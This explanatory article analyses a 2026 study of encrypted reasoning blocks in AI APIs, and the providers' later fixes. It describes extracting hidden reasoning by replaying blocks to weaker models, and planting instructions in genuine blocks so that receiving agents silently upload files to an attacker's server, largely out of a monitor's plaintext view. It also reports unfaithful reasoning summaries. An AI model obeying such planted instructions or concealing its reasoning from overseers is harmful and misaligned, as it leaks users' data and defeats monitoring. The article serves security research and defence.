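Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and recovered its reasoning for each one. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers had the model that produced the reasoning count the tokens in the recovered version. The median ratio of recovered to billed tokens was 1.00 for all three providers, according to a companion post that co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner wrote for Snyk, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the billed length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries customers normally receive.

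This makes some kinds of error unlikely. If Haiku 4.5 had ignored the block and solved the problem itself, its text would have been too long for some problems and too short for others. A summary would have been consistently too short. But a matching length doesn't show that the words are right. If block B in the travel example mentions a 35-minute connection and the weaker model copies it as 55 minutes, the token count will probably stay the same. The researchers accept that they can't verify every token and call the weaker models "fuzzy" decoders.

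Another test used agent sessions from ClawBench, a benchmark in which models do online tasks for an invented person. The researchers knew which personal details the benchmark supplied, and they found many of them in the decoded reasoning, including the person's name and street address. The person's password or session token appeared in Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning but not in GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's reasoning may never have contained them, so their absence doesn't mean decoding failed.

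These checks are good evidence that the text came from inside the blocks and was mostly complete. They are weaker evidence for any particular sentence in it, so conclusions that depend on a single sentence are less certain.

### What hidden reasoning can reveal

The obvious use for the recovered text is distillation, because a trace gives a competing model the steps to imitate as well as the final answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who didn't have GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning, so they trained a model to guess it from the visible answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on the guesses scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. Real traces ought to be at least as useful, but Panfilov and colleagues report no training run that measures the advantage.

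The researchers used the recovered traces to look for signs that open-weight models had learned from Claude. For each of 30 difficult exam questions, they placed the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning at the start of the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 wrote the rest of its reasoning and its whole answer. The researchers then measured how much of the wording at the start of Opus's answer also appeared in Kimi's.

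The average overlap rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on science and mathematics questions, and from 0.203 to 0.289 on other questions. The same insertion made no significant difference to another open-weight model, Inkling. Kimi K3's answers also didn't move significantly towards Inkling's when it received the start of Inkling's reasoning. A very short piece of inserted reasoning can therefore change the style of an answer that comes much later, at least in some models. These results don't show whether Kimi K3 responds this way because of its training data, and the researchers state that their analysis can't establish distillation.

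Recovered reasoning can also contain harmful information that the model left out of its answer. In the one example the researchers give, Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with advice to manufacturers, but its decoded reasoning included vulnerable makes and weaknesses that thieves exploit. Providers accept harmful content in reasoning so that the traces stay useful for monitoring, but this approach depends on the reasoning staying hidden. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, therefore treats protecting exact traces as a matter of cybersecurity as well as competition.

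Ordinary customers, not just attackers, can receive inaccurate summaries of a model's reasoning. The researchers compared decoded reasoning with the summaries the APIs supplied and found what they call a considerable number of unfaithful ones, though they give no rate. On one competition problem, Opus 4.8 began its reasoning by recalling the problem and stating its answer, but the summary described a model working through the geometry. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was a dense analysis of cases, but the summary contained no mathematics.

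A company that keeps these summaries as a record of why its agent acted could be misled even if nobody has edited them. The comparison relies on the decoded text being accurate, but a wrong digit wouldn't affect it much, and it is hard to see how a copying error could turn a summary without mathematics into pages of working.

### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish complete records of agent sessions, for example to let others check a benchmark result. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Hugging Face, a platform for models and datasets. They decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks in these sessions, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude. The collection also included Gemini sessions, but none of the decoded blocks came from Gemini, so the scan doesn't show whether strangers could read one another's Gemini blocks.

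It does show that they could read GPT and Claude blocks on a large scale, despite OpenAI's organisation check.

The researchers used a language model to flag anything in the decoded text that looked private, then a second, stricter pass to remove placeholders, variable names and other false alarms. After both passes, 1,028 blocks (0.3% of the total) contained at least one genuine private item. They came from 328 sessions (4.9%). The percentage is much higher for sessions because each had 47 blocks on average and was counted if any one of them contained a private item.

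The first pass flagged 27,165 blocks, but the researchers report judging 6,950 in the second pass and don't explain what happened to the others. If the others were never judged, the count of 1,028 is too low, possibly by a lot.

The paper gives several totals for private items, which makes these counts harder to follow. The table below groups the paper's detailed categories. Each column counts distinct values, so a password that appears in ten blocks counts once.

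| Kind of item | All sessions | Without benchmark sessions | Of these, found only in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials in the paper's abstract come from all sessions. Elsewhere the researchers give a total of 912, which leaves out the "other" row, and a total of 704, which includes that row but leaves out benchmark sessions. Personal data in benchmark sessions often belongs to an invented person, and all nine payment cards came from those sessions. The two totals leave out different things, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

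The 704 items from genuine user sessions are the most useful measure of harm to real people, but they vary in seriousness. They include 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. Another 279, about 40%, are file or repository paths, many of which would be of little use to anyone.

The results include file paths even though the instructions for the second pass list them among the things to reject. The instructions also allowed a whole group of values to be accepted if one of them was genuine, so some paths may have been counted along with a password found beside them. That would inflate the count of technical identifiers most. The second pass also judged credentials by their form and ignored any sign that a key had been cancelled, so the number of keys that still worked is unknown.

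Of the 704 items, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible part of the session. The researchers suggest that a user may have removed an item from the readable text before publishing, or that the agent may have brought it in from its stored memory without mentioning it. The decoding could also have produced a wrong value. The 640 items that also appear in the visible text are good evidence that the decoding was generally accurate, but the session contains nothing to check the other 64 against.

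The number of exclusive items could also understate the risk. Most of the 62 API keys were also visible in the published text, where a reader could find them without decoding anything. But if every user had removed the keys from the visible text, all 62 would still have been in the encrypted blocks. A user who wants to publish a session safely can't edit those blocks or find out what is in them.

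The researchers found that asking an agent to remove private details from a session can copy those details into its hidden reasoning, because the agent often goes through the history there and lists the values it has to remove. GPT-5.2 Codex did this with the API keys in a repository that its user was about to publish. In another published session, Haiku 4.5 noticed that a user had pasted in a real key, wrote the key out in full in its reasoning, and then reasoned that it must not repeat the key in its reply.

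Suppose the travel company asks its agent to anonymise a conversation and publishes the result. The readable text no longer contains the traveller's name or passport number, but the last reasoning block may list both. The company would have to delete the reasoning blocks before publishing. Panfilov and colleagues advise assuming that anything sensitive the model reasoned about in already public logs has been exposed.

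Published logs are convenient to study but probably not typical, because people choose what to publish and much of this material came from benchmarks and open-source programming. Private logs from companies' own agents may contain far more sensitive data, as the researchers expect, but an attacker would first have to obtain them.

### Instructions planted in encrypted blocks

Reading a block harms the person it came from, but an attacker can also plant a block to harm whoever continues the conversation. The attacker doesn't need the key, only a genuine block in which a model has accepted a malicious instruction. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this once with OpenAI's models and once with Anthropic's.

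For OpenAI's models, they obtained a block in which the small model o4-mini had accepted an instruction to back up presentation files to an outside web address. They replayed the block to GPT-5.6 Sol along with an unrelated request for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol's script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the outside address, although nothing in the readable conversation had mentioned a backup.

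The demonstration with Claude was closer to how people use agents. The researchers inserted a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of the record of a long automated research task. The block's reasoning contained an instruction to keep notes on the research method in a file and send the file to the attacker's server after every update. Opus 4.7 then continued the task in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and uploaded the file each time it changed.

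Agents can spend hours on tasks like this, so it makes sense for people to resume a run somebody else has shared instead of paying to repeat it. But they then have to accept reasoning from a stranger without being able to read it.

In an ordinary prompt injection, the command is readable text in a web page, document or tool result. A filter can search for it beforehand, and the user can find it afterwards. Developers also train models to be suspicious of commands that arrive this way. But only the provider can read the command in a planted block. The block passes the server's integrity check because it is genuine, and nothing marks its text as coming from elsewhere to warn the model.

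An attacker who plants a block also doesn't have to imitate reasoning. Unlike a chain-of-thought forgery, the planted text is a model's actual reasoning and arrives in the reasoning section, so a classifier that looks for reasoning-like text in web pages would miss it.

Both demonstrations hid the instruction better than its effects. In the first, the user could read the script, including the upload, before running it. An agent working in Claude Code sends a file by issuing a command, and commands normally appear in the readable record. The researchers say the attack leaves no plaintext traces for a monitor to catch, which is true of the instruction. But a monitor that checked the agent's actions and flagged the use of an unfamiliar server in a research task might still have caught the attack.

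The researchers describe one success with each pair of models but don't say how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown. They also don't report testing the same instruction in an ordinary message. The instruction to OpenAI's model was phrased as a sensible precaution against losing data, so Sol might have followed a readable version of it too.

Willison, commenting the day after the paper came out, thought that models treat their own reasoning as sacrosanct and are much more likely to obey instructions found there. He may be right, and the earlier experiments with inserted reasoning fit his view, but those mostly involved harmless tasks, and two demonstrations are too few to measure the effect. The demonstrations do show that an encrypted block from one model could carry an instruction into another model's work, and that neither the server's check nor the receiving model stopped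 it.

In both replays, a weaker model's reasoning influenced a stronger one. Fable 5 could still receive reasoning from weaker models, though no other Claude model could read Fable 5's reasoning. The researchers don't report trying to plant a block in Fable 5, so we don't know whether it would have been harder to influence.

### Disclosure and the first fixes

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues gave Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers full technical details and early results from the scan. They kept the recovered secrets in an isolated system and deleted them after counting. All the model providers acknowledged the report, a better response than Green had received in May. The same attacks failed when the researchers later retried them.

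The researchers attribute this to the providers' changes. In the companion post, Panfilov and colleagues say the main change was a stricter check that makes a reasoning block valid only in the conversation and for the model that produced it. One way to do this, they say, is to include information about the session in the cryptographic calculation. This is a co-author's summary, and the providers' checks differ in detail.

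A failed attack doesn't by itself show which defence stopped it. The server might reject the block, accept it but drop the reasoning, or pass the reasoning to a weaker model that has since been trained to refuse. The difference matters to people whose secrets are in published logs. Their secrets can't be extracted this way if the server no longer decrypts old blocks for strangers, but a more persuasive request might still extract them if the model's refusal is the only protection.

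Even with a perfect context check, someone in the original conversation could still ask the model to repeat its reasoning. The researchers therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" and warn users never to treat it as a safe place for confidential data. The check is still a real improvement, because it forces an attacker to deal with the strong model's own defences instead of choosing the weakest model available.

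### The same technique in use

Others discovered this too. On 30 September, OpenAI reported that it had stopped a campaign to extract reasoning from its models. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model in another conversation write it out in plain text.

OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the pattern. By 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Panfilov and colleagues were also testing OpenAI's API in early July, but a small research team can't account for activity on that scale.

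This is the strongest outside confirmation of the paper's central finding. It comes from the company whose models were affected, and the campaign began before the paper appeared. It confirms that people could extract reasoning by replaying blocks, but not the paper's figures for accuracy or leaked secrets. The campaign, as described, didn't involve planted instructions.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stressed that the operators had not broken the company's encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations. That is consistent with everything Panfilov and colleagues found. The server decrypted the blocks for the wrong people, so a developer's password in one of those blocks could be exposed even though the encryption was never broken.

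OpenAI also called the method "novel". Getting a model to copy out a whole trace went beyond what Green had managed, but he had reported the underlying replays to the company in May. With hindsight, accepting foreign blocks was the flaw that needed fixing, whether or not anyone had yet found a way to exploit it.

OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and that he had asked Moonshot AI for comment. The attribution and the finding that Opus 4.8's reasoning changes Kimi K3's style do little to support each other, because the campaign targeted OpenAI's models and Opus belongs to Anthropic. The style test also can't establish distillation.

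OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its monitoring and fixed the bug that had let users decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another. It didn't say when it fixed the bug. Johnson says the outside researchers reported to OpenAI in August, after the company had disrupted the campaign. OpenAI may therefore have begun work on the fix because of the campaign, and the paper's disclosure may have mattered more at the other providers. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability and that it had shared information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

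In October, Anthropic said its defences had reduced suspected extraction of reasoning by up to 99% (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*). That figure is the best result, not the average. It also covers only attempts that Anthropic suspected, so it would exclude attempts by any attacker who had found a less conspicuous method.

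## August 2026: proposals to tie reasoning to its conversation

The replay attacks worked because the providers' servers checked that a reasoning block was genuine, but not that it belonged in the request that carried it. In the same paper, Panfilov and colleagues proposed several ways to add the missing check, but did not build or measure any of them. The least demanding puts an account number into each block, and the most demanding keeps all reasoning on the provider's own servers. Similar checks have since come into use. Anthropic, for example, now ties blocks from its newest models to the conversation before them.

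### An account number in each block

The account number would go in the associated data, so the server would reject a block that came back from a different account. This check would require no stored records.

This check alone would have kept strangers from decoding the blocks in public logs. It would also stop a malicious traveller from using a block made in their own account to persuade the booking agent that they are owed a refund.

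Panfilov and colleagues say it is unclear why providers had left out the check. One possible reason is that it would hinder honest customers. Anyone who downloads a published agent session could no longer continue it with its reasoning intact, and a company that spreads its requests over several accounts would get the errors that OpenAI's organisation check caused in February. The provider also has to decide what counts as an account. If the number identifies the whole travel company, one employee can still replay another's blocks, but if it identifies a single employee, a conversation loses its reasoning when a colleague takes over.

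Because customers may share one encryption key, the paper also recommends random nonces and a check for repeats before the server issues a block.

None of this affects customers who replay their own blocks, as a company collecting reasoning for distillation would do.

### A chain from block to block

The next proposal ties each block to its conversation and to the reasoning block before it. The paper gives this formula:

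τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. In practice nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, so a matching hash is good evidence of a matching input. The symbol ∥ joins the items together, and n is the block's position in the conversation. user_id identifies the customer and session_id the conversation. The two salts are extra values, normally random, that make it harder to guess what went into a hash. The paper doesn't say who chooses them or where a stateless server would find them when a block comes back.

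The symbol τ has two meanings. Panfilov and colleagues define τₙ as the reasoning text of block n, but τₙ₊₁ on the left is a hash, which the server puts in the associated data of block n+1. With R for the reasoning text and L for the link to the previous block, the formula becomes:

Lₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(Rₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

In the travel conversation, the server would compute block C's link from the text of block B. When the client returns both blocks, the server decrypts B, computes the link again and uses it to open C. If somebody has removed or replaced B, the server can't open C.

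In this version, a link covers only one earlier block. Elsewhere the paper says that removing a block from the middle would force the provider to recompute every later hash, which is true only if each link also covers the link before it. The researchers may have intended this, since such chains usually work that way. For example, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) had already proposed a chain for an agent's stored history in which each new hash covers the previous hash, the signed tool request and the tool's result.

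A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the visible messages, although the surrounding text describes binding each user turn as well. If somebody changes the traveller's price limit from €300 to €3,000, every link still matches. In the main part of the paper, Panfilov and colleagues suggest a stricter version that would catch this change, because the authentication code for each block would also cover the exact prompt and the conversation before it.

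The chain also does little to protect the first block in a conversation, because that block has no predecessor. A stateless server has no list of conversations, so it would have to take the session number from the request itself. If the request contains only that one block, the server may have nothing to check the number against.

The researchers expect the chain to prevent large-scale extraction because an attacker would need a whole session instead of one captured block. This makes extraction harder in a long agent session, but a session with a single programming question may contain only one block. Preventing extraction in that case depends much more on which model is allowed to read the block.

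### Keeping the order after compaction

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a chained scheme could have. The weakest is order, which means the server can verify that one block came before another that depends on it. Full integrity is stricter and requires that nobody has removed any block in between. Leak monitoring means searching published text for copies of hidden reasoning and flagging the accounts responsible. Non-replayability means the server never accepts the same block twice.

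Leak monitoring is a task for the provider's staff and doesn't depend on the chain. It is difficult to do for customers with zero data retention, because the provider keeps no copy of their reasoning traces to compare with the published text.

Order and full integrity differ most when a client uses compaction. If the travel company's client replaces the first turn with a summary and removes blocks A and B, full integrity fails because two blocks are missing. Order can still hold, since C came before anything that followed it. The researchers therefore recommend a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that makes it possible to check some blocks without having the rest, rather than trying to guarantee full integrity for the whole conversation.

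Suppose the model reasons again before answering the traveller's last question and produces block D. The server hashes the four blocks and combines the results in pairs:

h_AB = H(H(A) ∥ H(B))

h_CD = H(H(C) ∥ H(D))

root = H(h_AB ∥ h_CD)

After compaction, blocks A and B are gone but somebody has kept h_AB. When the client returns C and D, the server computes h_CD from them, combines it with h_AB and compares the result with the stored root, without needing the text of A or B. If the two match, C and D are unaltered, nothing is missing between them, and they follow the two blocks that the client removed.

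The provider would keep the root, or a few hashes from lower in the tree. A typical hash is only 32 bytes, but the provider would have to store one for each conversation and update it whenever the model produced a new block. The API would no longer be fully stateless. The tree also covers only the reasoning blocks, so it wouldn't protect the summary, which is now the model's only source for what happened in the first turn.

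The researchers warn that tying every block to the entire earlier transcript would break compaction, forking and switching to a cheaper model. They are right about compaction, because a summary changes the text that precedes every remaining block. The provider could avoid this by writing the summary itself and resealing those blocks.

Forking is less of a problem than they suggest. If the travel company tries two replies to the same request, both branches have the same beginning, so the blocks from before the fork still follow the messages that produced them. Those blocks would fail only if the server gave the new branch a new session number and checked them against it. The paper's solution is to let the new branch inherit the chain up to the fork. Changing the model doesn't alter the transcript either, so blocks would fail only if the server also checks which model produced them.

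### A block that the client has to send again

The rule against accepting a block twice can't work as written, because a stateless API requires the client to resend old blocks. The server would accept block A when the client sends it with the search results, then reject it when the client resends it with the traveller's request to book.

A workable version would apply to the state of the whole conversation. The server would accept old blocks as history but would continue a conversation only from its latest point. That would stop somebody from restoring a copy saved before the booking and getting the agent to buy a second seat. Rajagopalan and Rao use such a rule. Each agent's history has a number that increases with every update, and the system rejects a request that carries an old number. Something has to store the current number, since it's impossible to tell from a request alone whether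 its number is the latest.

A more complete chain has the same limitation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), published in November, proposes a way for customers to verify that a provider ran the model it advertised. Each turn ends with a hash of the model, the session, the turn number, the previous hash, the visible request and reply, the hidden history passed to later turns and a random value. This covers the visible messages that the August formula leaves out. But to detect a rollback or a fork, the customer must keep the latest hash they have verified. If the provider is instead checking the customer, the provider has to keep this record.

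Such a record would create problems for honest customers. A customer who tries two continuations from the same point sends the server the same history as an attacker who restores an old copy. A client whose connection fails may also need to repeat a request that the server has already answered. The provider can't determine the sender's intent from a hash, so it can either allow these uses or guarantee that a conversation only moves forward.

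The travel company may do better to block a second booking than to stop the model from reading the same reasoning twice. *TRAP* (2026), a study of replayed tool results in agents, tested tickets that are valid for only one action. The agent still received the replayed result, but the system rejected the invalid action before it changed anything. In the failures tested, this prevented every wrong final outcome, as did a stricter defence that kept the replayed result from reaching the agent. The travel company could give its booking tool a ticket for each seat that a traveller approves, without any help from the provider. An agent that continued from an old copy might still try to book, but the booking would fail because the ticket had already been used.

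### Refusing blocks from other models

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that the server reject any block from a different model version than the one the customer is using. This would have stopped Haiku 4.5 from reading Opus 4.8's reasoning, as well as both of the instructions they planted, which a weaker model had produced for a stronger one to read.

The rule conflicts with another aim of the paper, letting customers switch to a cheaper model mid-conversation. If the travel company switched from Opus to Sonnet after the second turn, Sonnet would not receive the reason for passing over the cheaper flight. The server could at least drop the old reasoning and continue, so the traveller would still get an answer.

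Looser rules leave some of the risk in place. If stronger models could read weaker models' blocks but not the reverse, extraction through a weaker model would fail, but instructions planted in weaker models' blocks could still reach the stronger ones. Another option, which OpenAI uses, is to let models in the same family reuse each other's reasoning. Its documentation gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as an example. The researchers used Luna to decode the others' reasoning, so a family rule needs further checks to prevent this.

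Panfilov and colleagues concede that even under the strictest rule, the model that receives the reasoning can still read it. They recommend training models to refuse requests to repeat it, whether or not the reasoning block is valid, but describe this as future work.

### What each check would catch

The table applies the checks to the travel agent. All four columns include authenticated encryption, which protects a block's content. The last three each add one check to the encryption. "Conversation" means the strict version, which covers everything before the block, including the visible messages.

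| Tampering | Content only | + Account | + Model | + Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody raises the price limit inside block A | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Somebody invents a new block | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A hotel chain uses the travel company's block C in its own conversation, with the same model | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| The travel company's client puts block C into a second traveller's conversation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
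| Somebody adds a block from a cheaper model in the same account, produced in another conversation | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Somebody changes the traveller's first message from €300 to €3,000 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Somebody removes block B but keeps block C | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the check covers earlier reasoning |
| Somebody changes the confirmation number, which comes after block C | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
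| A stranger replays the entire conversation from a published log, with the same model | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The travel company replays the entire conversation to a cheaper model | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The client restores an old copy that ends just before the booking | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An airline writes a flight description that imitates the agent's reasoning | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

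The conversation check catches the most attacks, but it can't detect the replay of an entire conversation, because every block still follows the right messages. The account and model checks catch two versions of that attack, so a provider has good reason to use all three.

Some tampering would go undetected under all of these proposals. A reasoning block can only be used to verify what came before it, so anything after the last block can be changed undetected until the model reasons again. Detecting the old copy requires a stored record, and the airline's description isn't a reasoning block, so the proposals don't cover it.

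### Blocks that are already public

New checks can't protect blocks that a provider issued before adding the checks. Panfilov and colleagues say that the only remedy is to retire the old keys and refuse every block sealed with them. Nobody could then use the API to decode the secrets in published logs, but customers couldn't continue their old conversations with the reasoning intact. Customers would lose less if the server dropped the old blocks without rejecting the request. An agent waiting for a tool result would be affected most, because it still needs its reasoning to finish the turn.

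To ease the change, the researchers suggest accepting both old and new blocks for a limited time. During that period, customers could submit stored conversations, and the provider would reseal the reasoning in the new format after confirming that the customer owned the original session.

That may be hard to confirm, since nothing reliably tied the old blocks to an account. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider may also have no stored conversation to check. The transition period also gives attackers more time to decode public logs. A provider could reduce the danger by accepting old blocks only for resealing and not passing them to a model until they are resealed.

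Revocation is a more selective remedy. The provider would watch for suspicious patterns, such as one account sending the same block in many unrelated conversations, and then cancel those blocks. It would have to keep a list of cancelled blocks, but not the conversations. If all customers share a key, the provider must cancel individual blocks, because cancelling the key would affect everybody. A developer who has published a log by mistake could also ask the provider to cancel its blocks. Revocation can't undo a leak, and an attacker may need only one successful request to read a block.

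### Keeping the reasoning on the server

The most demanding proposal is to stop sending the reasoning to customers. The provider would store it and give the client a random identifier, which the client would return with the next request. A published log would then contain identifiers instead of the reasoning itself, and the provider could delete the reasoning they refer to.

An identifier is as easy to copy as an encrypted block, so the researchers go too far when they write that this proposal would rule out replay and extraction altogether. If the server fetched the reasoning for anyone who sent a valid identifier, the same flaw would remain. However, the server can also record the owner, the model and the conversation, which gives it everything it needs to check a request. The provider could also change its rules later without replacing blocks on its customers' computers.

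Stored reasoning makes forking simple, since two branches can refer to the same record. OpenAI already lets clients branch from a stored response while it remains available.

The drawbacks are more storage, a more complicated API and less control for customers. Some customers can't use the feature at all. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company treats storage as switched off for organisations with zero data retention, even if a request turns it on. Customers who can use it may have trouble moving their reasoning elsewhere. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API wouldn't supply encrypted reasoning for stored responses, so the developer couldn't move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days.

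### Discarding the reasoning or making it readable

Panfilov and colleagues also question whether providers need to preserve hidden reasoning. A provider could delete the trace after each reply instead of storing or returning it. An attacker would then have no old reasoning block to decode and could not plant one in a later turn. Alibaba's recent Qwen models have a setting that controls whether they preserve their reasoning, and OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 omitted reasoning from earlier turns by default.

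However, an agent still needs its reasoning between the requests of a single turn. Fireworks AI, which hosts models, tells developers to return the reasoning between tool calls, in a design where each new turn starts afresh. An agent that spends hours on one instruction would gain little from this design, because its whole task may be a single turn.

For short turns, a provider could let each block expire after a few hours. The server could check the time without keeping records, and most published blocks would be useless by the time a stranger found them. But an agent that waited a day for a manager's approval would lose its reasoning. The model also couldn't consult its original reasons in later turns, as it needs to when the traveller asks about the cheaper flight.

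The opposite approach is to return the reasoning as readable text. A customer could then find a planted instruction, remove a password before publishing a log, or notice that a summary was wrong. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial interests aside, readable traces would be better for safety because many users, rather than a small group of researchers, could watch for problems. However, some of the reasoning they decoded from GPT-5 was so compressed that it was hard to follow, so users wouldn't always understand the text.

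Reasoning that customers can read would still need protection against tampering. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's blocks, customers could read a trace and the provider could still verify that the model had produced it. Providers could apply the same account, model and conversation checks to readable reasoning, but the extraction attack would be pointless because customers could already read the trace.

Without encryption, providers would lose their protection against distillation, and users could read harmful material that a model had considered but left out of its answer, such as the weaknesses in cars that thieves exploit. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Competitors would gain less from those traces, but the harmful material in them could still help someone steal a car.

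## August to December 2026: what providers now check and what developers must do

On 1 September 2026, three weeks after Panfilov and colleagues published their proposals, Anthropic began tying some of Claude's reasoning blocks to the conversations that produced them. It calls the new rules "preserved thinking". By December the rules covered seven models and also limited which models and accounts could use a block. OpenAI and Google have their own rules, which only partly overlap with Anthropic's.

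### The prefix check

A block's prefix is everything before it in a request: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages. In the prefix check, Anthropic's server tests whether the prefix has changed since the model produced the block. Any change makes every block after it fail. If the travel company changes the traveller's price limit from €300 to €3,000, blocks A, B and C all fail. If it changes only the flight search results, block A passes, but B and C fail.

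The check covers earlier reasoning as well as visible messages. A client that removes block B but keeps A and C should get an error, because the reasoning before C has changed.

By default, the server rejects the whole request and returns an error stating that the block "is bound to a different conversation". According to Anthropic, the error can also identify what changed, such as the list of tools or the first message that differs. Resending the same request doesn't help. A customer can instead set the server to drop the failed blocks and continue. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may produce far more output when its earlier reasoning is missing.

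Anthropic introduced the rules model by model. The dates below come from its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Fable is Anthropic's strongest model line for general use, and Mythos offers similar capabilities to approved organisations.

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check | Blocks limited to the account that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Created on or after 31 August | No |
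| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August | No |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August | Yes |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August | Yes |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about the seventh model, Mythos 5.1. In a migration guide from early September, Anthropic wrote that the model "doesn't run" the check, but the current documentation lists it among the models with preserved thinking.

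Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. The cut-off date also spared existing customers, whose software might have been editing old messages for good reasons. But on four of these models, anyone with an account from before 31 August can still rewrite the messages around genuine reasoning. Anthropic describes the error on Fable 5.1 as the default for newer accounts, so older accounts can probably turn the check on. That would help a company protect its own records, but an attacker would leave the check off.

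### Which models can use a block

The next table shows which other models' reasoning each model can use on Anthropic's own API. "Older models" means Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines.

| Receiving model | Can use blocks from |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Each other and other Claude models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Each other, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5, older models |
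| Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5, older models |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, older models |
| Haiku 5.5 | Older models |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Each other, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, older models |
| Opus 5 | Older models |
| Older models | Each other |

Among the newest models, developers can pass reasoning to a stronger model but not to a weaker one. Haiku 5.5 can't read Opus 5.5's blocks, so nobody can use it to decode them the way Panfilov and colleagues used Haiku 4.5. But a bad conclusion in a weaker model's reasoning can still reach Fable 5.2.

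If the receiving model can't use a block, the server leaves it out of that request without returning an error or charging for it. This omission doesn't count as a change to the prefix. Suppose the travel company runs the first two turns on Fable 5.1 and then switches to Opus 5.5 to save money. Opus receives none of the three blocks. If the company switches back, Fable 5.1 can use the blocks again, because the server never alters the client's copy of the conversation.

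A model switch can happen without the company choosing it, if one model refuses a request and another takes over. The replacement works without the first model's reasoning because none of the fallback models that Anthropic permits can read it.

### Which accounts can use a block

Blocks from the four models marked "Yes" in the launch table work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. In any other account, the server drops them without returning an error. "Account" here usually means a whole organisation, but it means an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock and a Google Cloud project on the Google-managed version of Claude. Anthropic says that accounts under the same parent organisation are linked automatically. This spares companies with several accounts much of the trouble a strict account check would cause.

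Anthropic can also refuse blocks from an account it has since banned or no longer considers in good standing. This applies when another account sends them to a Fable or Mythos model, Opus 5 or a 5.5 model. It resembles the revocation that Panfilov and colleagues proposed, but works by account rather than by block. It also implies that the server can tell which account produced at least some of the blocks it would otherwise accept from anyone.

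### Distillation, privacy and steering

Anthropic says the prefix check is mainly meant to counter distillation. It describes editing earlier turns as a common technique in distillation campaigns, which may use thousands of fake accounts. It says the account limit also helps protect people whose transcripts leak, because a block can contain private information that isn't visible when someone inspects the transcript. The limit also makes stolen or harvested transcripts less useful to distillers who move to new accounts after a ban.

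Neither of these is about steering an agent with a false history, but the prefix check does make some steering harder. A malicious traveller might submit a genuine block from another conversation in which Claude concluded that a customer was owed a refund. On Fable 5.2 that block fails, because the booking conversation didn't produce it. The traveller could try to lead the agent to the same conclusion within the booking conversation, but the text that persuaded it would have to stay there in readable form, because removing it would invalidate the block. An employee or an automatic filter might then notice that text.

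The check is much weaker against attackers who are willing to lose the reasoning. If they control the client, they can change €300 to €3,000 and delete all three blocks. The server then has nothing to compare, and Claude receives the false price limit as part of an ordinary conversation. They can get the same result by choosing the setting that drops blocks that fail the check. Anthropic has good reason to allow this, because honest developers need a way to continue after editing a conversation. The check therefore stops attackers from combining genuine reasoning with a false history, but they can still send the false history without the reasoning.

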